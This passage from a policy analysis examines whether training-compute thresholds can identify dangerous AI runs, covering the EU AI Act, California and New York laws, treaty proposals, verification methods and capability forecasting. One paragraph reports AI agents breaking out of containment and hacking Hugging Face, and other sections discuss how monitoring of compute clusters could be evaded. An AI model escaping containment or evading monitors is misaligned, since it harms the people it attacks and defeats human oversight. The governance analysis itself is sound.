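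Supporters of a list might place the largest training runs with nuclear power in the Commission's exception for ultrahazardous activities, but the two are only partly comparable. Any power reactor contains dangerous material, whatever its electricity is used for, whereas the damage from misuse of a model depends on what people do with it. Loss of control fits the comparison better because the model itself would do the harm, but much would still depend on which systems the developer had connected it to. The Commission could also leave reactors to special treaties, while no comparable body of international rules exists for AI training.

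All these objections count against using a number alone to decide which training runs the Prevention Articles cover. They are much weaker against a list like the one Barboza proposed, where listing an activity is a reason to investigate it. The regulator could then ask about safeguards, access and security before drawing any conclusion about risk.

### What a list would add

A developer chooses the planned training compute at the start, so it could tell from its own plans whether the entry applied. But two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the same run carried a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". The members who wanted an exhaustive list or none would object that the developer loses this certainty once a regulator can also require authorization for smaller runs. They would be partly right, but a state can preserve much of the certainty by providing that a developer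 below the threshold need not apply for authorization unless the regulator tells it to, and by setting a short deadline for the regulator to do so.

A numerical threshold also makes it harder to treat companies unequally. Officials who judge every plan on its merits may question a foreign company renting a local data centre more closely than a domestic company the government favours. If the law requires an assessment for every training run above a fixed size, both companies have to provide one for such a run, so the favoured company cannot avoid this first inquiry. The equality is only procedural, because two runs of the same size may carry very different risks.

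Governments are similarly tempted to favour their own industries over foreign victims. The International Law Commission (2000) heard the objection in debate that its draft discouraged what it was meant to achieve. A State of origin that finds a significant risk takes on further duties, so it has a reason not to look very hard. This incentive could be powerful with AI, because a government may regard its leading developers as a source of wealth and military strength, and a finding of risk could oblige it to send technical information to a rival and delay the training run.

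A list would take away such a government's easiest way to avoid the question, never beginning an assessment, though the government could still be dishonest about the size of a risk. A list would also help the State likely to be affected. That State could start by asking how much computing power a run had used, which is a factual question, instead of having to dispute another government's judgement of danger.

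How much protection this gives depends on who chooses the number. The Commission left national lists to each state, so a government could set its threshold just above the largest run its own companies were planning. States could prevent that by agreeing on a common number, though amending it would be slow, as it was for the Espoo parties. Even without an agreement, a government whose threshold was ten times higher than everyone else's would be expected to explain why. It could not defend the threshold simply by citing its own law, as Costa Rica found when it relied on a domestic exemption for its road.

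## How is a training run measured against a compute threshold?

A regulator can apply a compute threshold only if it and the developer would calculate roughly the same figure for the same run. The European Union has published the most detailed instructions for the calculation, because its AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware.

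### Two ways to count

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two numbers in its plan:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model will process. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the model, for a total of about six.

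A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters, the active ones, process each token. For such a model, P should be the number of active parameters. A model with two trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active, would need about the same compute as the model above. A regulator who put the total number of parameters into the formula would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of five.

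The second method needs no information about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds and H is each chip's peak speed. U is the utilization, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. If 25,000 of them ran for 42 days (3.63 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilization, the total would be

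25,000 × (3.63 × 10⁶) × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer can make both estimates from its training plan, so the European Commission expects an estimate before the main pretraining run. It accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A run estimated at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be over the EU's threshold even at the bottom of that range. But a run estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might use 1.17 × 10²⁵, so a developer that expects to finish just under the threshold has to keep counting the compute it uses during training.

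The rules also have to define an operation. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and an H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the operations in a run done in 16-bit numbers.

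### What belongs in the total

Pretraining compute is easier to count than the rest. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, but it is often unclear what that covers.

The compute used in post-training is hard to predict because, in reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each task, and the developer may not know how many it needs until it sees how fast the model improves. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, that would add 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the compute used to learn from them. The European Commission does not require developers to count the training of a separate model that only scores the attempts.

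Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data. The compute used to generate this data counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10.

Compute spent on failed experiments usually doesn't count toward the threshold. The European Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through what the researchers learned, as well as compute spent on safety tests. An abandoned run whose weights the developer discards would presumably be excluded too. If the developer instead restarts from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy should count, since the new model builds on it.

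The same reasoning applies to models built on earlier ones. A developer that merges two models, or starts training from an old model's weights, has to include the compute that went into them. But if a new model is distilled from an older one, meaning it learns to imitate the older model's answers, the European Commission does not require the developer to count the older model's training compute. A company could therefore use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model into a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

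The compute count also depends on where one run ends and the next begins. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's life, so several small rounds of later training can push it over the threshold. *Article II* of a draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, available on the website If Anyone Builds It, instead defines post-training as a training run of its own. The treaty gives post-training a separate compute limit, which is lower. It also classifies any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, so developers could not use old models to escape that limit.

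### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider, usually the developer, must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also extend these duties to models below the threshold on other grounds.

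The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Since the provider should make its estimate before pretraining, the duty to notify can arise before the run starts. The provider does not need permission to start training, whereas the Prevention Articles require the State of origin to authorize a covered activity before it begins.

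A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It might argue, using forecast test scores, that the model will fall well short of the most advanced ones. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards, so the invented runs B and C, which differ only in their safeguards, would both remain in the class.

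Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the limit for a model in the high-risk class is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit must notify the European Commission and take on the same risk duties. The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large.

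For the Prevention Articles, the AI Act's main drawback is that its duties depend on the EU market rather than on where the training takes place. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access in France is covered, while one that trains a model in France purely for research may not be. The European Commission does treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to a service for customers. France would be the State of origin for the research run, but it could not rely on the AI Act to learn about it.

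The threshold remained in force after the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amendments addressed problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ presumption as in force in September. The European Commission can change the number without a new law. The Commission's plans for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

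California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run intended to exceed that figure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report on a particular model only when they release that model. The law applies to developers during training, but it does not require them to tell the state about a planned run.

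New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will take effect on 1 January 2027. After the signing, the state amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, including the 10²⁶ threshold. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours but, like SB 53, does not require them to submit a compute estimate before each run. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have treated distillation more strictly than the EU does, because it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

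In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report ongoing or planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report very large computing clusters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, saw this reporting as a first step towards risk assessments, and perhaps government approval, before each frontier run. He expected the 10²⁶ threshold to rise over time so that it would cover only a few systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report planned runs.

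### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter rules. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI. Four give a numerical threshold: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025.

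| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The proposed thresholds range from 10²² to 10²⁷, but the lowest and highest serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin at 10²², while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would prohibit training above 10²⁷. Even among proposed bans, the thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000.

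The proposed limits would allow very different amounts of AI development to continue. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁴ would rule out a run even a tenth that size. A ban at 10²⁷ would allow a run 50 times larger, as long as the developer had a licence. A low limit also leaves a margin for better training methods, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities.

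But a low limit is much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, but that one with 1,000 is difficult to tell from an ordinary commercial building. At 40 per cent utilization, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but would need 80 years to reach 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a size that would take about five years to reach the threshold for their ban.

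The strictest drafts also come closest to the prior authorization that the Prevention Articles require. Under *Article IV*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a government would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before the run started. Smaller runs would need no report. The report would include the training code and a compute estimate, and the agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. The agency could refuse the run if it did not get enough access to the data, or take more time to decide, but the run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could also ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

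The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes in its *Summary* (2026) an agreement whose technical body could revise the thresholds to keep them current. The body's director could change the most important ones immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need approval from the governing council.

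### Who checks the figures

Under existing rules, regulators mostly rely on what companies tell them. In the EU, a provider's notification must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider made it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April 2026 that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to check that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

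Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to examine many compute estimates closely while also testing models.

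A regulator could still catch a large misstatement by comparing the results of the two methods. The 42-day run on 25,000 chips would take about 25 million chip-hours. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company would have billing records, which Ansari considers usable for this purpose today. If those records showed 60 million chip-hours, the regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been doing. This check is harder if the developer owns its data centre or divides the work among several cloud companies.

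Electricity records provide a rougher check. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 25,000 H100s would draw about 25 megawatts, but a climate simulation on the same chips could use just as much. Software can help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against a developer trying to disguise its work. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use.

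The State of origin can make these checks more easily because the data centre is on its territory. It can demand records from the developer, the cloud company and the electricity supplier. A State likely to be affected has no such power. It might find a large data centre by satellite, but it could not tell from the images how much compute went into any one model.

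## Does training compute pick out the dangerous runs?

Even an exact compute figure helps a state only if large runs tend to be more dangerous than small ones. A state that relies on a compute threshold can miss a dangerous run below it or raise a false alarm over a harmless run above it. How often it makes these errors depends on how closely danger correlates with compute.

### The case for compute

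Heim and Koessler gave the first full defence of using training compute to pick out risky runs in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it is the best available way to choose which general-purpose models a regulator should look at more closely. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or its operators lose control of it.

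Compute also has practical advantages. A developer knows its compute budget before training begins, which is when the Prevention Articles require the state to decide. Outsiders can also partly check the figure.

A developer also can't train a model without compute. It can keep a new training method secret in a single file, but it needs chips and power to use it. By the hardware formula, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilization. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, that costs $140 million. Few companies can afford that for one run, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms and leaves few enough developers for a small regulator to manage.

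Supporters can add that a compute threshold may catch dangers that no test looks for. Testing whether a model can help with viruses and computer break-ins reveals little about whether it can run a fraud across thousands of bank accounts. A run ten times larger than any before would cross the threshold whatever the model turned out to be good at. In law, this is a stronger reason to open an inquiry than to find a risk, because precaution requires a plausible account of how the harm would come about, and a run's size alone is not such an account. The argument also assumes that unfamiliar abilities appear first in the largest runs.

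Later defenders of compute thresholds make weaker claims. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind that compute was becoming a worse guide to ability. It still expected the most advanced abilities to come from the developers that spend the most on compute. On this view, a threshold only has to identify models that deserve scrutiny, not predict how capable they will be.

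### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so for years this debate relied on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in ability.

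Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same statement on X. A reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* quotes him as referring to most of the year's Claude models, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The discussion also reports his clarification that the figure includes post-training. An EU regulator would also want to know how much compute went into synthetic data, since the EU counts that too.

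According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss powerful models and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

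That makes the proposal more credible than a request for lighter rules would be, though a rich company can also afford compliance more easily than a new rival can. Limiting the proposal to large developers suits a law meant to spare start-ups, but it is harder to justify under the Prevention Articles, since a hospital abroad suffers the same damage whatever the developer's revenue.

Agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. McCandlish said the rules did not cover this incident because they relied on the higher threshold of 10²⁶. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position slightly differently, saying the state found that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law also limits reporting to certain kinds of serious incident,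 so the compute threshold may not fully explain why the hack wasn't covered.

The word "most" leaves room for important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the reply on LessWrong, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He guesses that several earlier Opus models fell below that threshold. If he is right, the company's strongest models are still above it, and compute is a better sign of danger than the headline suggests. But these are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov now thinks his earlier figure for the Opus 4 models, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, may have been about four times too high. A foreign government estimating a run's size from prices and chip counts could easily make the same mistake.

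Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026). He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So compute may still be a way to identify the leading companies, even if it no longer shows which of their runs are dangerous.

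### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a level of ability that needs C₀ FLOP today will need

C = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models from different years on a common scale of ability, even where the models had taken different tests. They could then compare how much compute models of similar ability had needed, and estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

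The table compares this with a slower rate of twofold a year. The costs again assume H100 chips at two dollars an hour.

| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Cost | Compute needed at twofold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million | 5 × 10²⁵ | $70 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $35 million |
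| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $650,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $18 million |

At the faster rate, a university department could in three years afford to produce an ability that only a few companies could afford to produce today. The same ability would still cost as much as a fair-sized office building at the slower rate. These two outcomes would need very different policies, and the evidence does not clearly favour either rate.

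The slower rate is close to the result of a small experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained and tested models using different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

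Their result is probably too low for frontier training. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of SB 53's threshold, and they left out post-training and anything companies had kept secret. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements also work better in larger runs. In his invented example, the mixture-of-experts design makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times more efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times more efficient.

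The same point is a reason not to extrapolate the sixfold rate too far. If some of the gains appear only in large runs, a developer loses part of them as it shrinks the run. The last figure in the sixfold column may therefore be too low, and the university department may have to wait longer.

Progress could also speed up. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could raise abilities faster even if runs stay the same size. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs could account for some of the faster fall, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency.

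All of these rates are also hard for a regulator to use because they describe general ability. Nobody has shown that the compute needed for skill at breaking into networks or designing a virus falls as fast as the compute needed for skill at school mathematics.

### Abilities that add little to the total

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. More compute therefore usually meant a larger model that had learned from more data. Post-training has since weakened the link between compute and capability. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, was probably built on the older GPT-4o. Epoch AI reports that o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 48 for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent on hard competition mathematics, up from 50. Epoch AI thinks the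 reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though OpenAI has not published the figure.

Suppose a model's pretraining took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reasoning training that added a tenth would bring the total to 9.9 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's threshold, even though the model's abilities might have changed a great deal. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, which suggests that the effect has been broad.

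Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reasoning training, so more of them may cross a threshold through post-training alone. That would mean fewer missed runs, but total compute would be no easier to interpret. Two models with the same total could have very different abilities if one developer used nearly all its compute for pretraining and the other used half for reinforcement learning.

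Part of o1's improvement came from spending longer thinking about each question when someone uses it, and training thresholds don't count that compute. Adding it to the total would not help much. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples generated ten million tokens while working on one problem, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it would take more than a million problems of that length to reach 10²⁵. Yet long reasoning on a single problem could let an attacker find a serious flaw in a power company's software.

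Tools have a similar effect. A model that can search the web, run code and read a database can do tasks that it cannot do alone, and a company can add those tools months after the state has approved the run. A state that wants to take tools into account has to ask the developer how it plans to deploy the model, since the training plan won't show this.

### Small specialized models and scattered runs

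Biology offers the clearest examples of small models that may be dangerous. Some models learn from the sequences of DNA or proteins in living things instead of from text, and researchers use them to design medicines and enzymes. In the wrong hands, such a model might help to design a more harmful virus. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the formula in the previous section, its training took about

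6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The DNA model's training compute was about 1/45 of California's threshold and well below the EU's. The EU's extra duties cover only general-purpose models, so they probably wouldn't apply to a DNA model of any size. President Biden's executive order would have covered this one, because it set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

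A special threshold of that kind reduces missed runs, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary medical research. The content of the training data is a better guide to the danger, and a regulator would learn more from asking about it than from a precise compute estimate. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to limit what the model could do with them. Another developer could include those genomes and use the same amount of compute.

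A compute threshold can also miss a run that is split between countries. Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among data centres in three countries that each set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If each government counts only the computation on its own territory, each will record 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and none will ask for an assessment, even though the run is just as dangerous as if it had taken place in one building. Governments can prevent this by making the developer report the total for the whole run, but each then has to rely on records that another country holds.

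The gap is harder to close when developers divide the work by stage. If a developer pretrains a model in one country and post-trains it in another, the second country sees a small run that begins with a very capable model. It needs to know the model's history as well as the size of the new run. States should expect some developers to arrange their work so that less of it counts toward any numerical threshold.

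Training is also easier to hide when it takes less compute. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN points out that some proposals for international agreements assume that monitors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If such a model takes less compute than the drafters thought, smaller clusters could train it, and monitors have more places to search. Nesov replies that the size of this problem depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. In his hypothetical case, one of the Fable models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and new methods then made training three times more efficient. Matching that model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and a training run that large is hard to hide.

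### Hooker's warning

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, had predicted much of this trouble in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones released a year or two earlier, and developers were making large gains from better data and from methods applied after pretraining. She concluded that the thresholds then in force were short-sighted and unlikely to reduce risk. If governments insisted on using compute, she wanted the thresholds to be updated as the field changed and combined with a broader index of risk.

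Legislators mostly did the opposite. California and New York both adopted a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations after her essay appeared, and the EU kept its threshold of 10²⁵. Anthropic's disclosure now supports her main point, because a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ has already failed to cover models that advanced the frontier.

Her essay is less helpful to a state that has to decide before training starts, because most of what might go into a broader index, such as test results, is not available by then. A government that stopped using compute as a measure altogether would have to rely on the developer's intentions, its data and its earlier models, all of which take more judgement to assess than a compute figure.

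California has begun to consider broader rules. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to decide which companies and models the new duties covered.

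### Would a better threshold help?

Anthropic's remedy is to lower the compute threshold. An invented example shows what a state would gain and lose by doing this. Suppose that in one year developers start 10 runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, of which 6 are dangerous; 90 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, of which 9 are dangerous; and 900 between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, of which 5 are dangerous. Two biology runs below 10²⁴ are also dangerous.

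| Threshold | Dangerous runs flagged | Missed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 15 | 7 | 85 |
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 2 | 980 |

The first reduction catches nine more dangerous runs and adds 81 false alarms, while the second catches only five more and adds 895. Neither catches the biology runs. The real numbers are unknown, but the pattern is likely to be similar because developers train many more small models than large ones, and most small models are harmless.

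Whether 85 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to a developer after the state flags its run. That number is acceptable for catching nine dangerous runs if the developer only has to fill in a form and answer questions for a week. But if developers have to wait six months while foreign governments study their plans, the same threshold would needlessly hold up most of a country's AI industry.

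A lower threshold also goes out of date. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes up for about 15 months of progress at a sixfold yearly gain, or a little over three years at a twofold gain.

A state could instead write a rule that lowers the threshold each year by the measured gain in efficiency. In principle, this would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of ability, and the number of missed runs would not grow as methods improved. But the state would have to choose a rate. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would stand at 2.8 × 10²⁴ if the state assumed sixfold annual gains and at 2.5 × 10²⁵ if it assumed twofold gains. If the state guesses too low, it misses runs that it meant to catch, and if it guesses too high, it flags many harmless ones. Even with the right rate, false alarms would increase every year, because more organizations could afford a run above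 the falling threshold.

Belfield, by contrast, expected the threshold to rise over time. Hooker's threshold would also move with the field, because it would compare a run with other recent ones. Such a rule might cover any run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. It would produce few false alarms and suit a state worried mainly about abilities that nobody has had before. But it would miss a run that copied last year's most dangerous model with little compute.

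Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on whether old abilities remain dangerous. Once hospitals repair the software flaws that last year's models found, a new model with the same skill adds little risk. Protecting people against a new virus takes longer. A state might reasonably raise its threshold for hacking risks as the largest training runs grow, and lower its threshold for biological risks as training becomes more efficient. But developers would then have to say in advance what a general model will be good at.

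Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter, with closer study of the runs it flags. California's expert advisers took a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), treating compute as a low-cost initial screen that works best alongside other measures. Using compute this way makes false alarms much less of a problem, because the state can clear a harmless run after a brief review. It also answers much of Hooker's criticism, because a first filter doesn't depend on 10²⁵ FLOP being the point at which models become dangerous.

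However, if the state studies only the runs that cross the threshold, a dangerous run below it goes ahead unexamined, no matter how good the study is. The state can set the threshold lower, though, if crossing it triggers only a quick check. In the invented example, a quick check at 10²⁵ would be far easier to defend than full authorization at that level.

The state can find some of the remaining runs by looking at developers as well as individual runs, which Epoch AI also suggests considering. Once a company has trained one model above the threshold, the state could ask about all its later runs, whatever their size. This rule would cover the smaller Claude models if any of Anthropic's other models exceeded 10²⁶, and it would fit Kaplan's view that the leading developers still need enormous amounts of compute overall. It would add false alarms, since large companies train many small models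 for routine purposes, but those companies can describe each routine run in a few lines. The rule would not cover a small laboratory training its first model on virus genomes. For that case, the law needs a trigger unrelated to compute, such as the kind of data in the training set.

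## Can a model's capabilities be forecast before it is trained?

Compute and training data are inputs to a run, but a state mainly wants to know what the finished model will be able to do. Developers want to know too, because a frontier run can cost more than $100 million. They usually predict the pretraining loss from the training plan, then estimate what a model with that loss will be able to do. They are good at predicting the loss but much worse at predicting abilities.

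### From the plan to the loss

As developers make models larger and train them on more data, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call the equations for such curves scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict every next word. Researchers find the constants by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. Hoffmann's team got E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

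For the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, these constants give

L = 1.69 + 406/(4 × 10¹¹)⁰·³⁴ + 411/(1.5 × 10¹³)⁰·²⁸ ≈ 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.084 = 1.820

If the developer doubled both the parameters and the tokens, the run would need four times as much compute, about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the loss would fall to about 1.796. The total loss would change little, but the part of it that training can remove would shrink by almost a fifth.

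The constants hold only for one training method and one kind of text, so each developer has to estimate its own. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from trial models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such forecasts can be accurate because the loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, so chance variation mostly cancels out, and because the trial models learn in the same way as the large one. An outsider who knows only the planned size of a run would have to guess the constants, so a state that wants a good forecast of the loss has to ask the developer for its trial results.

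### Why abilities are harder to predict

Because the loss is an average, even an accurate forecast of it does not show which abilities will improve. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems, using trial models with up to a thousandth of its compute. It had less success predicting results on a test in which models judged whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test, which suggested that GPT-4 would do poorly, but it answered almost every question correctly.

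An ability can also appear suddenly while the skills behind it improve steadily. Suppose breaking into a hospital's network takes 20 steps, and the attack fails if the model gets any of them wrong. If the steps are independent and the model is equally likely to succeed at each, its chance of completing the attack is its success rate at one step raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
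|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
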